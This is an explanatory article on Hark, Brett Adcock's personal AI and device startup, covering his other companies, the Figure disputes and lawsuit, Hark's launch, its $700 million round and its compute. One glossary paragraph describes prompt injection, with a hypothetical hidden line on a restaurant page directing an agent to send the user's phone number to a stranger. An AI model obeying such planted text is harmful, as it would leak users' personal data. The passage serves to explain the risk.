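# Hark, Brett Adcock's personal AI and hardware company

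## What Hark is and who founded it

Hark is an artificial intelligence company in San Jose, California. It builds AI models meant to know the person using them, and devices meant to run those models. Brett Adcock, an American entrepreneur who also runs the robot maker Figure AI, founded Hark in late 2025 and launched it publicly on 24 March 2026. So far, Hark has released only software. Hark Pro, an assistant for the web, phones and Mac computers, came out on 6 October 2026, and a part of Hark's software called Handoff can operate a web browser to finish a task for the user. Curry (2026), in *Figure AI Founder Bets on ‘Family’ of AI Devices*, reported at the launch that Hark aimed to build a family of devices. Hark had shown none of them by early December 2026.

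When Hark raised money from outside investors in May 2026, it had not disclosed its headcount, the form of its hardware, a target price, a launch market or a customer pipeline, according to The Next Web's *Brett Adcock’s AI hardware startup Hark raises $700m at $6bn valuation*. Part of the case for investing was that Adcock had, as The Next Web put it, shipped hardware before, at Archer and at Figure. However, "shipped" covers very different things at those two companies.

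### Adcock's earlier companies

Adcock, born in 1986, grew up on a family farm near Moweaqua, Illinois, and was building web businesses at sixteen. He started an engineering degree at the University of Florida but graduated in business in 2008. In 2013 he co-founded Vettery, an online marketplace that matched job seekers with employers who needed technical staff. The Adecco Group, a large staffing company, bought Vettery for $100 million in 2018. By October of that year Adcock had moved on to aircraft.

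Archer Aviation, which Adcock founded with Adam Goldstein, develops electric air taxis that take off vertically and then fly forward on wings. In February 2021 the company aimed to run a network of them over Los Angeles by 2024. While Adcock was there, Archer listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021, won a conditional order from United Airlines for 200 aircraft, and built a full-size demonstrator called Maker, which first flew, under remote control, in December 2021. Adcock stepped down as co-chief executive in April 2022 and left the board in May.

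Archer's air taxi service has still not started. In November 2022 the company unveiled Midnight, the four-passenger aircraft it plans to produce, and promised service by 2025. It flew more than 400 test flights in 2024 and holds a federal certificate to operate as an air carrier. But as of late 2026, Midnight had not taken off vertically with a person on board or begun the flight tests that the US aviation regulator requires for certification. Archer's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $1.6 million. Adcock can hardly be held responsible for the 2025 date, which the company set after he left, but the 2024 target dates from his time as co-chief executive. It is generous to say that he "shipped" at Archer, because when he left, the company had a demonstrator and a stock market listing.

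He still runs Figure, which he founded in the same month he left Archer's board. Figure makes humanoid robots, which have two arms and two legs and are meant to work in places built for people. In November 2023, when the company was about eighteen months old, Adcock told Fortune (2023) that if humanoids could take on work people did not want, "we can sell millions of humanoids, billions maybe". Figure had raised tens of millions of dollars by then and had recently released a 38-second video of its robot walking through a test facility, but it had no prototype ready for market. It planned to start with fairly simple work, such as in a retail warehouse, and to improve the robot with each version, as Apple does with the iPhone.

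Figure announced a partnership with the carmaker BMW in January 2024 and within weeks raised $675 million from investors including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.6 billion. That August it unveiled Figure 02, a robot that Adcock told TIME could do 80% to 90% of manual human tasks. In September 2025 Figure announced a further round of more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, fifteen times that of early 2024. It unveiled its current robot, Figure 03, the following month.

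The best available check on what the robots can do came a year later from Figure itself. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock, Figure said in September 2026 that the latest version of Helix, the AI model that controls its robots, had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or about 56%. The trials took place in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the model had not trained. Unfamiliar homes are a hard test, and Figure could have left the number out if it only wanted to impress. Still, the robot failed or stalled in the other 183 trials, and it was newer than the one Adcock had credited with 80% to 90% of manual tasks two years earlier. Adcock's earlier claim was about the share of all manual work a robot could do, while the Helix result is a success rate on chosen chores, but it is difficult to see how the earlier claim could have been right.

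In a podcast interview published on 16 November 2026, Adcock said he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but stressed that he could not promise it. Figure would sell the robot to consumers only after proving it safe and reliable.

Adcock started his other company, Cover, in October 2023 while remaining at Figure. It aims to prevent school shootings with AI-based security technology, some of which it licenses from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Three years later, Modern Robotics & A.I. still describes Cover by that aim and names no school that uses its technology.

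At both Archer and Figure, Adcock raised very large sums before the product was in wide use. This isn't improper, since aircraft and robots cost a great deal to develop before there is anything to sell. Adcock argues that money turns a limited robot into a capable one. When Figure signed a $3.5 billion computing deal in September 2026, he said the company was "largely constrained by data and compute". The early money will look well spent if more data and computing power make one model good at almost any physical job; otherwise, Figure will have paid for a lot of hardware that still needs carefully controlled surroundings. A *Forbes* profile in October 2026, quoted by Modern Robotics & A.I., was cautious and called the gap between the robots' present abilities and Adcock's forecasts "wide".

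Brett Adcock started Hark with $100 million of his own money, according to a report in The Information cited in Mike Kalil's *Figure AI CEO Launches New $100M Embodied AI Lab*. By May 2026, the company was valued at $6 billion but had not publicly shown a device.

### The disputes over Figure

The BMW partnership is the main source of the argument over how much work Figure's robots really do. In April 2025, Del Rey (2025), a technology correspondent at *Fortune*, questioned how Figure had portrayed the partnership, writing that Adcock's comments and the company's videos had created the impression of a new era in robot manufacturing. A commercial agreement is weak evidence of such a change, because it could involve a fleet of robots on a production line or a single machine on trial. To tell which, one would need to know how many robots were working, for how many hours, on which tasks, and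 how often a person had to step in.

Figure has not since settled the dispute over its robots' work for customers. In December 2026 Modern Robotics & A.I. described the BMW work as a trial, named the retail group Catalyst Brands as another customer, and noted that Figure had published few deployment numbers. Adcock said in his November interview that Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on its campus and a factory that could build about 40,000 a year at full rate, but neither number measures how many robots are working for customers.

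On 18 November 2026 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival robot, said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, and gave the example of a robot that could no longer find an apple once somebody had moved the table. Five days later Adcock posted his latest response to doubters, a 41-second clip in which a Figure 03 robot picks up an apple, then finds it again after a person moves the table. He called the performance "zero shot and fully autonomous", meaning that the robot had no training on that particular task and no human operator. The robot in the clip does what the one in Musk's example could not, but this is the company's own video of one short task, and nobody has independently tested Figure's home demonstrations.

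Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in federal court in the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him days after he took safety concerns to its executives, and that it had earlier dismissed several of his warnings and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. According to KMJournal, he warned Adcock and a senior engineer, Kyle Edelberg.

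Gruendel has more than twenty years' experience in robot safety. Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* recounts his central technical claim, that in testing Figure 02 produced more than enough force to fracture a human skull. The complaint also relies on timing. Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, only weeks after a raise and a good review, and he alleges that the company cut back its safety plans once its funding round was done. If the dates are right, they make a dismissal for poor work less plausible but don't rule it out.

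A Figure spokesperson said that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance", that his allegations were false, and that Figure would discredit them in court. No trial had tested the claims as of early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The suit is about robots rather than Hark's software, but it is relevant here because Gruendel alleges that Adcock, who runs both companies, put speed ahead of a safety warning.

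### The basic terms, by way of a restaurant booking

Hark's software works on screens and accounts, and describing it requires some specialized terms. The following example shows how assistants of this general type handle the request "Book a table for four near my office on Friday evening." Later sections cover Hark's own design.

The central component is a foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and can then adapt to many uses. It isn't specific to restaurants and could also draft a letter or explain a bill. If it is multimodal, it can work with several kinds of input or output, such as text, speech and images. This is useful here because the user may speak the request, while the restaurant's booking page is visual, with a calendar, buttons and perhaps a photograph.

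The model acquired its abilities in training, well before the user spoke. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage. For text, the model repeatedly predicts the next small piece of a document, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely next time. Over very large amounts of data, the model learns what a reservation is and that "Friday evening" probably means dinner. Mid-training continues the process on data the developer has selected for a purpose, such as pictures of web pages matched with descriptions of what each button does. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. The developer gives it worked examples of bookings to imitate, and may also let it attempt bookings and give it a reward, in effect a score, when one succeeds. The reward makes the choices that led to success more likely. A company that starts from somebody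 else's pre-trained model can skip the most expensive stage and concentrate on the later ones.

The model doesn't learn the user's office address from any of this training. For that, the assistant needs persistent memory, which is information about the user that the system keeps between sessions. Typically the software stores this information outside the model, as notes or records, and adds the relevant ones to the request. So the model might receive the sentence about Friday along with an office address, a preference for eating at half past seven and a note that one regular guest is allergic to nuts. The user has to say less, but an outdated note can cause errors that are easy to miss. If the user changed jobs last month, the assistant may book a table on the wrong side of the city.

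Now it has to make the booking. A computer-use agent is an AI system that works a computer as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The model can't do this by itself, so it depends on a harness, the software that sends it pictures of the screen, carries out its actions and limits its steps. When the model receives a picture of the booking page, it replies with an action, such as clicking the box for the number of guests. The harness performs the click and sends back a new picture. They repeat this process for the date, the time and the user's name. If 7:30 is full, the model has to decide whether 8:00 will do or whether to ask the user. If the restaurant requires a deposit, a well-designed harness waits for the user's approval.

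A booking like this might take twenty actions. An agent that gets each one right 98% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, would complete all twenty correctly only about 67% of the time (0.98^20). Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how an agent can look fluent at every step and still fail at the task. Clicking "reserve" may produce only an error message, so the agent should find the restaurant's confirmation on the screen before telling the user that the table is booked.

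A proactive assistant suggests or starts actions without being asked. In the same example, it might have found three visitors in Friday's calendar and offered to find a table. Prompt injection is text in a web page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. A line hidden on the restaurant's page could instruct the agent to send the user's phone number to a stranger, and the agent would read that line in the same input as the opening hours.

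## From private lab to public launch, November 2025 to March 2026

Hark became public knowledge on 18 December 2025, when The Information reported on a memo Adcock had sent to Figure's employees and investors. The new lab would build "human-centric" AI able to "think proactively, recursively improve and care deeply about people", according to the report as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Mystery AI lab that poached iPhone Air designer revealed*. Adcock had put in $100 million of his own money and would remain Figure's chief executive. Hark's first cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI training, had gone online on 15 December. The Information could not find out how large the cluster was.

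Thinking proactively is the clearest of these aims. "Recursively improve" is harder to interpret. In AI research, it usually means that a system helps to build a better version of itself, which then helps to build a still better one. For a personal assistant, it could mean something more ordinary, such as learning from the user's corrections. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches new AI lab Harc with $100M of personal capital* (2025), a talk-show summary that misspells the company's name, describes the AI as thinking "recursively" rather than improving recursively, which is a different claim. Hark's launch release in March does not mention recursive improvement. The closest feature it describes is a memory that adapts to the user over time.

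Adcock kept the idea of AI that cares. *Meet the former Apple designer building a new AI interface at Hark* (2026), PoweredbyAI's repost of a TechCrunch interview, includes part of an internal memo from January in which he wrote that current models "feel quite dumb". He wanted something closer to Jarvis, the AI assistant in the *Iron Man* films, or to the film *Her*, with systems that "genuinely care about the people using them". Training a model to sound affectionate is much easier than training it to put the user's interests first. The comparison to *Her* doesn't settle which Adcock had in mind, because the man in the film falls in love with his operating system.

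The $100 million was about half of one percent of Adcock's fortune, which Observer's *Flying Car Billionaire Brett Adcock Launches Startup to Build Personal A.I* (2026) put at $19.1 billion, though much of that is presumably Figure stock and hard to spend. Adcock funded Hark alone at first, so it had no outside investors to persuade, which partly explains why people knew so little about it. Hark also had less to spend than some competitors. TBPN Digest noted that well-known researchers and executives had recently raised billions for new labs.

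### When Hark began

Accounts of Hark's start differ by about five months. On launch day, TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches Harc, a new AI lab building 'personal intelligence'* (2026) said the lab had spent eight months in stealth, which would mean it began in late July 2025. In January, 9to5Mac reported that Hark had launched "just a few weeks ago", which points to December. November is also possible, because Hark's future head of design left Apple that month to join a then-unnamed AI startup.

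The firmest date is 29 October 2025, when Adcock AGI Inc., of Palo Alto, applied to register HARK as a trademark, according to TrademarkDir's *HARK Trademark*. The application covers virtual assistant software and hardware for "intelligent voice-controlled devices". An earlier copy of the record, trademarkregistration.app's *HARK*, also lists the hardware, so Hark didn't add it later. Adcock therefore had the name, and at least an interest in devices, before November. The application doesn't show that anyone was working on a device by then, because trademark lawyers tend to claim every product a client might one day sell.

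The July date has some support from a job advertisement. Mike Kalil recounts that Adcock advertised that month for two "hardcore recruiters for a special project" who would work directly with him. Adcock didn't name the project, but a new lab would be expected to look for recruiters shortly before it starts hiring. Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares, has probably mixed Hark's records with another firm's, so the small financing that its *Hark stock* page dates to 8 July 2025 shouldn't count as further support. The page names outside investors at a time when Adcock was by all other accounts the only funder, and it describes Hark as a maker of "communication and connectivity technology".

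Adcock most likely began preparing in July, had settled on the name by the end of October, and had staff and working computers by mid-December. "Late 2025" is a fair founding date if a lab counts as founded once it has staff and computers.

### Abidur Chowdhury's move from Apple

Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the industrial designer Abidur Chowdhury had left Apple for an AI startup. On 6 January 2026 it identified the startup as Hark, where he had become head of design. Chowdhury was born in London and took a degree in product design and technology at Loughborough University. *The iPhone Air can't catch a break* (Smith, 2025) lists his earlier employers as the British firms Layer, Cambridge Consultants and Curventa. He also ran his own consultancy from 2018 until 2019, when he joined Apple.

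In September 2025 Apple chose Chowdhury, a designer little known outside the company, to narrate the two-minute video introducing the iPhone Air, its thinnest phone at 5.6 millimeters. The phone got good reviews but sold poorly, and Smith cites supply-chain reports that Apple cut production by more than 80%. Chowdhury left Apple two months after the launch.

Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that the departure had nothing to do with the phone's sales, despite its suspicious timing. Designers had been leaving Apple for years, and almost the whole design group had changed since its longtime chief, Jony Ive, left in 2019. Cult of Mac's *Apple loses major iPhone Air designer to AI startup* quotes Bloomberg's report that Chowdhury's exit "made waves internally" because he was a rising figure in the team, which suggests that Apple didn't push him out. According to PoweredbyAI, he left after meeting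 Adcock and accepting his vision. He said in the same interview that he had at first thought generative AI was a passing fad, but that successive models changed his mind.

Hark has described his old job generously. In its launch release, Hark called him "the lead designer for the iPhone at Apple". Independent accounts are more modest:

- AppleInsider calls him one of the iPhone Air's designers.
- Gizmodo's *The Designer Who Presented the iPhone Air to the World Has Left* gives him a "key role" in developing that phone.
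- Observer has him as an industrial designer who worked on iPhone and Mac products.
- Cult of Mac uses "lead designer" in a heading, but only for the iPhone Air, and in the text he merely "helped shape" it.

The TechCrunch interview comes closest to Hark's version. It describes Chowdhury as "credited with leading the design team" behind the iPhone Air and other recent models, without naming who gave him the credit. TechCrunch published it on launch day after talking to Hark, so it may not be independent on this point. The evidence supports the view that Chowdhury was a prominent designer who played a large part, perhaps the leading one, in one iPhone, but not that he led design for the iPhone as a whole.

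The slight exaggeration in the press release, though normal, mattered more than usual because Hark had no product to judge, so people had to judge the company by its staff's past work. Gizmodo's *Figure AI Founder and iPhone Air Designer Team Up on Mystery AI* (2026) described hiring Chowdhury as the most remarkable thing about the company so far.

### The announcement of 24 March 2026

Hark promised a multimodal AI that would combine speech, text and vision with an awareness of context. Its personalized memory would learn the user's preferences, goals and aspirations. It would anticipate needs as well as answer prompts, and converse aloud in real time. Curry reports that Adcock told Bloomberg the first model would focus on speech and memory.

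These abilities depend on one another. Suppose a woman has a flight on Thursday evening and her afternoon meeting overruns. An assistant can offer to move her taxi only if it remembers the flight and can tell that the meeting hasn't ended, which requires a steady supply of information, either from her calendar and messages or from a microphone in the room. Unless it makes the offer quickly and briefly, she may find it easier to call the taxi company herself. Being proactive is therefore probably the hardest of the four promises to keep, because a failure in any of the others would affect it.

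In the release, Hark gave no speech response time, model test results or price. People could request access, but they couldn't use anything yet. TBPN Digest pointed out that early adopters would have to compare the system with existing models to see whether it was worth having.

Chowdhury gave the clearest description of Hark's purpose. He believed AI could take over small tasks such as filling in forms, moving information between devices, booking travel and planning a home renovation, which took up "entire evenings" and sat at the back of his mind while he worked. The goal is appealing, but nearly all of this work already happens on websites and in apps, so a good browsing agent on an ordinary laptop could do much of it.

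Hark employed about 30 engineers in early January, and Adcock wanted a staff of 100 by the middle of the year. At launch the company had more than 45 researchers, engineers and designers. By 30 March he was putting the number above 50, with roughly two-thirds from leading AI labs, according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches Harc AI lab* (2026). He called the hiring market the most competitive he had seen.

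Observer named some of the recruits. Mingbo Ma, Xubo Liu, Xianfeng Rui, Kainan Peng and Zhihong Lei had been senior researchers at Meta's Superintelligence Lab. David Narajowski and Dave Wilkes came from Apple, where their work included product architecture and audio hardware. Others came from Google, Amazon and Tesla. In the release, Hark said its hardware engineers each had more than ten years' experience with widely used consumer devices, and that together they covered mechanical and electrical design, firmware (the software built into a device) and the supply chain. Hark was evidently serious about making devices, since a company planning only an app wouldn't need people who know how to source parts. Still, 45 people is a very small team for developing foundation models and several devices at once.

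Hark planned to release models and software first, "as soon as this summer", with devices "soon after". It had arranged for thousands of Nvidia chips to come online in April to train its models. In the TechCrunch interview, Chowdhury confirmed only the summer release and wouldn't describe a device, though he said he was no great believer in wearables. The software promise could be checked within six months, but "soon after" set no deadline for the devices.

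### The case for building the model and the device together

Adcock's strongest claim in March was that personal AI "only becomes possible when the entire stack is built together". The stack is the model, the software around it, the device and the way a person uses them. Most companies make only some of these. Most users of OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, reach it on other companies' phones and computers.

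Hark's argument starts with a complaint about existing phones and computers. Chowdhury said that intelligence now arrives as an app or a website, on top of systems designed before it existed, when it could be "at the base layer of everything we touched". In practice, a phone's operating system controls when an app can use the microphone, how long it can run in the background and how much of other apps it can access. An outside company's assistant has to work within those rules, which Apple or Google can change.

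Hark also argues that a personal AI should listen and see in real time and work continuously through the day. It concludes that an app that is inactive until someone opens it won't be enough, and that it needs its own hardware. The company's public argument went little further, and its release didn't explain what joint design would improve in engineering terms.

Delay is the easiest part to infer, because Hark promises natural conversation. When a person asks a question aloud, the system has to detect that she has finished speaking, send the sound to a data center, work out an answer, turn it into speech and play it. If each step took a fifth of a second, she would wait a second for every reply, which soon becomes tiresome. A company that supplies only the model can speed up only the middle of this process. If it also designs the device, it can put a small model there to detect the end of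 a sentence or answer simple requests without sending data elsewhere.

Choosing the sensors gives a similar advantage. Models generally work best on input that resembles their training data, and a company that picks its microphones and cameras can train on recordings from those parts. Adcock came close to this argument in an interview. According to TBPN Digest's summary, he said Hark's research centered on understanding images and on models that gather data as they interact with the world, an area he thought other labs had neglected in favor of text. A Hark device in daily use would be an obvious source of such data, although this connection is an inference.

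Memory is a weaker reason for new hardware, because a phone can access an assistant's stored records as well as any other device. A new device would change how much goes into those records. An app receives what the user types or says to it, while a device that listened all day might also pick up a promise she made to a friend over dinner. Hark promised the memory but didn't explain why it would need special hardware.

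That dinner also raises a privacy problem, because the friend never agreed to be recorded. A company that designs the whole product could process the sound on the device, keep one line of text and delete the recording. It could also fit a switch that physically disconnects the microphone. But it could just as easily collect far more than Apple or Google would allow an app to collect, so its control makes good privacy possible but no more likely. Hark didn't make the privacy argument in its launch release, and it would be wrong to assume protections the company hasn't promised.

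The drawback is cost, which is also missing from the release. Hark has to pay for training models as well as for components, factory tooling, unsold stock and repairs. The schedules also conflict, because hardware designers must choose a chip, a battery and an amount of memory long before a device goes on sale, while AI models change every few months. The device may go on sale with a chip too weak for the model people want by then, or it may sit finished in a warehouse because the model isn't good enough. A buyer who dislikes any one part also has a reason to return the whole product.

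The record of earlier AI gadgets is poor. Gizmodo calls the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit r1 "disastrous"; both were supposed to reduce reliance on smartphones. 9to5Mac also lists Limitless and Bee among AI hardware companies that larger firms have bought or the public has nearly forgotten. Curry argues that the smartphone already works well as an AI device because it has excellent cameras and plenty of processing power, and that people find it more natural to talk to a phone than to a pin or a pair of glasses. Meta's smart glasses are the best-known success in the category, with seven million pairs sold in 2025, compared with 1.2 billion smartphones sold worldwide.

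The case for joint design is good for fast speech and for anything that has to run all day, but much weaker for the form-filling and travel booking that Chowdhury described. Adcock's "only" goes too far. It also conflicts with Hark's plan to release software first, which depends on people getting real use from it on the devices they already own. That order may well be sensible, because software is much easier to fix after release than hardware, but the first test of Hark's ideas would then leave out the hardware that supposedly made them possible.

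### One founder, two companies

Adcock could already try Hark's models on Figure's robots, which had cameras and microphones. By the end of March, the robots were using Hark's voice API, which let them send requests to Hark's speech software over a network and get replies. According to the TechCrunch interview, Hark's models were also "being trained on Figure's robots", though the purpose wasn't clear. This training presumably gives Hark data from the robots, which may be more valuable than the voice service Hark supplies to Figure. In December, Mike Kalil had guessed that Adcock wanted to earn money from robot data beyond Figure's own products, but acknowledged that Adcock had never said he planned to sell it.

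The Real Deal (2025) reported that Figure moved its headquarters in early 2025 to a 98,700-square-foot building at 3960 North First Street in San Jose. TrademarkDir lists the same street address for Hark Labs Inc., which now appears alongside Adcock AGI in the trademark record. Figure and Hark were also to share a data center from April 2026, with each taking and paying for half the building.

Hark and Figure have much in common, but Adcock said in the 30 March interview that he keeps them separate for focus. Figure's models have to predict physical things such as grasp, touch and movement, while Hark works on consumer electronics and on models for a Jarvis-style assistant. PoweredbyAI cites a person familiar with the companies' plans who said there was no intention to combine them. Adcock expects the two to grow alongside each other, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Hark Hires Ex-Apple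 Designer Abidur Chowdhury*.

The answer is reasonable but incomplete. Teaching a hand to pick up a wet glass has little to do with remembering someone's travel plans, and a team told to do both might do neither well. But Adcock's own goals combine the two. According to TBPN Digest's summary, he said at the launch that he wanted an AI that talks, remembers its user, and can see and touch the world. A household robot fits that description better than a small gadget would. It would also need much of what Hark is building, such as the ability to take spoken instructions and remember where the plates go. TBPN Digest suggested that customers might eventually be able to use the same Hark assistant on several kinds of machine, but called the idea speculative.

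A separate company also has financial advantages, though Adcock hasn't offered them as reasons. He could start Hark without asking Figure's investors for money, keep a much larger share of it, and later sell stock at a price unrelated to robots. If the devices fail, Figure doesn't bear the loss. Richard Socher similarly started a new AI lab recently while remaining at an existing company, and TechCrunch compared Hark and Figure with Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla.

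The arrangement gives Adcock a conflict of interest. As chief executive of both companies, he has to decide how to divide his time between them and which one gets an engineer that both want. The companies are right to pay separately for the data center they share. They need to do the same for the voice software and the robots' data, which are much harder to value than a share of a building's rent.

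The conflict hardly matters to many investors, because they own part of both companies. Parkway Venture Capital led the $1 billion round that Figure (2025) announced in September 2025 and the round that Hark announced in May 2026. Eight of the twelve investors named in Hark's announcement, including Nvidia, were also named in Figure's. If value moves from Figure to Hark, they lose on one holding and gain on the other. But Macquarie Capital, LG Technology Ventures and T-Mobile Ventures backed Figure and are not on Hark's list. They and any Figure employees who own stock only in Figure have more reason to care how Adcock divides his time.

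## The May 2026 funding round and what it can buy

On 21 May 2026, two months after its launch, Hark announced that it had raised more than $700 million at a valuation of $6 billion. This was its Series A, usually a startup's first large round of outside money. Parkway Venture Capital led the round. Four of the other eleven investors were chip makers or their venture arms: Nvidia, AMD Ventures, Intel Capital and Qualcomm Ventures. The rest were Align Ventures, ARK Invest, Brookfield, Greycroft, Prime Movers Lab, Salesforce Ventures and Tamarack Global. Hark didn't say how much each investor put in.

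Two law firms that worked on the deal have published notices that match Hark's account. DLA Piper (2026) advised Parkway, and Latham & Watkins (2026) represented AMD.

Hark had not released a product when investors funded it. According to *Hark Raises $700M Series A at $6B* (2026), an article on Technologies.org, Adcock argued that the big labs had left a gap by not putting personal AI for consumers first. Anthropic was concentrating on coding tools, and OpenAI was turning toward business customers and a stock market listing. The article adds that Apple, Google, Meta and Samsung also want the consumer market for personal AI.

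### What the $6 billion means

Hark's $6 billion valuation is post-money, according to both its own release and Latham & Watkins, which means it includes the $700 million raised. The investors therefore valued the company at about $5.3 billion before the round, and their $700 million bought about 11.7% of it (700/6,000).

Adcock and any other existing shareholders kept the remaining 88%. On paper, the company he had started with $100 million was worth $5.3 billion about half a year later, or 53 times as much. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology companies and their job openings, lists the $5.3 billion as value that Hark has "created". That description is generous, because the investors agreed on a price for a 12% stake and nobody has offered to buy the rest at that price.

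The headline valuation may also overstate what the ordinary shares are worth. Investors in rounds like this usually buy preferred stock, which often entitles them to their money back before other shareholders get anything. If Hark agreed to such terms and was later sold for $1 billion, the new investors could take $700 million and leave $300 million for everyone else, although they own only 12% of the shares. Post-money value is the price of a preferred share multiplied by the total number of shares, so it counts ordinary shares as if they were worth the same as preferred ones. Hark hasn't disclosed what kind of stock it sold.

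Parkway had also led Figure's 2025 round, which gave it a large stake in Adcock's reputation and made it less likely to be skeptical of his next company's value. But Hark said the round was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than it accepted. If so, others were willing to pay the same price, though most of the investors Hark named had also backed Figure.

Hark had about 70 employees at the time, according to *Hark Raises $700M Series A at $6B*, so the round valued it at roughly $86 million per employee and raised about $10 million for each. The valuation mostly reflects what investors hoped a well-known founder could do with a lot of money, and has little to do with what the staff had made.

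Hark grew from about 30 engineers in January to more than 45 staff at its launch in March and about 70 by May. The job site Jobbi reported in the spring that Hark had posted 40 openings and wanted to hire 100 more people, which would bring it to about 170. At that size, the same valuation would come to $35 million per employee. Adcock had earlier aimed for 100 staff by the middle of the year, but it is unclear whether he reached that target.

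In July, TrueUp counted 47 openings at Hark, including 25 in software engineering and only three in hardware engineering. Hark may already have filled its hardware jobs by then, or it may have been putting software first. Job listings don't show which, and companies often leave old ones up.

### Why chip makers invest in their customers

A chip maker that buys stock in a customer hopes to profit from the shares, but it also learns early what the customer will need and helps fund its chip purchases. Hark's four chip investors probably hope to sell it different things. Nvidia makes the chips on which Hark trains its models. Qualcomm is best known for phone processors, and Intel and AMD for personal computer processors, so these three may be more interested in eventually selling Hark parts for its devices. AMD would presumably also like to replace Nvidia in Hark's data center.

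Hark may value having Nvidia and AMD as shareholders because they could help it get chips. The Next Web argued that their backing would probably make chips easier for Hark to get than for most of its peers, at a time when supply often limited what AI hardware companies could do. *Hark Raises $700M Series A at $6B* compares the list of investors to an insurance policy. Chips were so scarce that *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that helps AI labs find chips to rent, likened trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. According to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), the median on-demand price of the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of the previous generation rose only from $1.35 to $1.60.

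The less friendly interpretation is circular demand. If Nvidia invests $50 million in a startup and the startup spends $50 million on Nvidia chips, Nvidia records a sale and still owns the shares. Its revenue grows, but partly because it supplied the money. This becomes dangerous when many customers depend on such funding, because chip sales then look like evidence that people want AI products, when some of those sales reflect only investors' continued willingness to pay for the chips.

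Figure, Adcock's other company, is a clearer example than Hark. In September 2026 it signed a $3.5 billion computing deal with Nscale, which rents out AI chips, and it intends to expand the deal to more than $6 billion. The plan covers up to 100,000 Nvidia chips in Barstow, Texas, with the first due in the second half of 2027. Nscale is investing in Figure under the same agreement, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, is also a Figure shareholder. Figure has a real use for the computing, but its initial commitment is larger than all the money it has raised. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI plans $3.5 billion humanoid supercomputer build* puts that total at only about $2 billion and notes that Figure hasn't explained how it will finance the whole plan.

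The order of events at Hark is evidence against the strong form of either interpretation. Hark announced its deal for Nvidia chips in March, when Adcock was still its only known funder, so it evidently didn't need Nvidia as a shareholder to get its first cluster. It had also agreed to buy Nvidia's computing before Nvidia's investment became public, although the two companies may have been discussing both at once. The stake could still help Hark get its next cluster, but the published terms don't include a guarantee of any chips.

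Hark is also too small to make much difference to Nvidia's sales. If it spent its entire Series A on Nvidia chips, that would be less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for one quarter, which IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* puts at $75.2 billion. The concern about circular demand applies to hundreds of such customers together. In August, according to Fortune, Nvidia's finance chief said that about half of its data-center business came from customers other than the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds. Some of those customers are governments and established businesses that don't need Nvidia's money, but the share is large enough that the financial health of smaller buyers matters.

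### What the Nvidia cluster could train

In March, Hark said "thousands of NVIDIA B200 GPUs", which are Blackwell-generation data-center chips, would come online in April for multimodal pre-training and post-training. Hark hasn't given the exact number, and it isn't clear who owns the chips. SiliconANGLE's *Hark raises $700M+ to build ‘personalized intelligence’ devices* (2026) calls the cluster "on-premises", which suggests Hark runs it at its own site. But Hark described a deal to expand its computing capacity, and it shares a data center with Figure. That arrangement sounds more like a lease.

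A worked example shows roughly what such a cluster can do. Assume that Hark has 4,000 chips and uses them all for 90 days on a single model. At 16-bit precision, a common format for the numbers in AI training, a B200 can perform at most about 2.25 × 10^15 operations (additions or multiplications) per second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so assume they reach 40% of that maximum. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

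4,000 × 7.8 million × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 2.8 × 10^25 operations

Each assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two. With 2,000 chips the total would be 1.4 × 10^25, and with 8,000 it would be 5.6 × 10^25. Training at 8-bit precision, which doubles the chip's maximum speed, would also raise the total. But no lab can give its whole cluster to one model for three months, because it also needs chips for small experiments, post-training and repeating failed runs.

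By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a short piece of text or other data). This total of 2.8 × 10^25 operations would therefore be enough to train a model of 100 billion parameters on about 47 trillion tokens. Outside estimates of the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, are about the same, and better training methods now produce a better model with the same amount of computing.

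It is still far less than the leading labs have. They seldom publish how much computing went into a particular model, so their data centers are the best guide. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) describes a Texas site that OpenAI probably uses, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) covers a larger one in Memphis that serves Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the site's owner, SpaceXAI. The research group measures both sites in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the H100, Nvidia's previous generation of chip. One B200 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s at 16-bit precision.

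| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time needed for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Hark, if it has 4,000 B200s | about 9,100 | 90 days |
| CoreWeave Denton | 253,000 | about 3 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | about 18 hours |

The last column assumes that a whole site works on one model as efficiently as the small cluster does, which wouldn't happen in practice. Even so, a lab with access to a site like Denton could run Hark's biggest experiment many times in the months Hark needs to run it once. That matters because training a good model takes a lot of trial and error.

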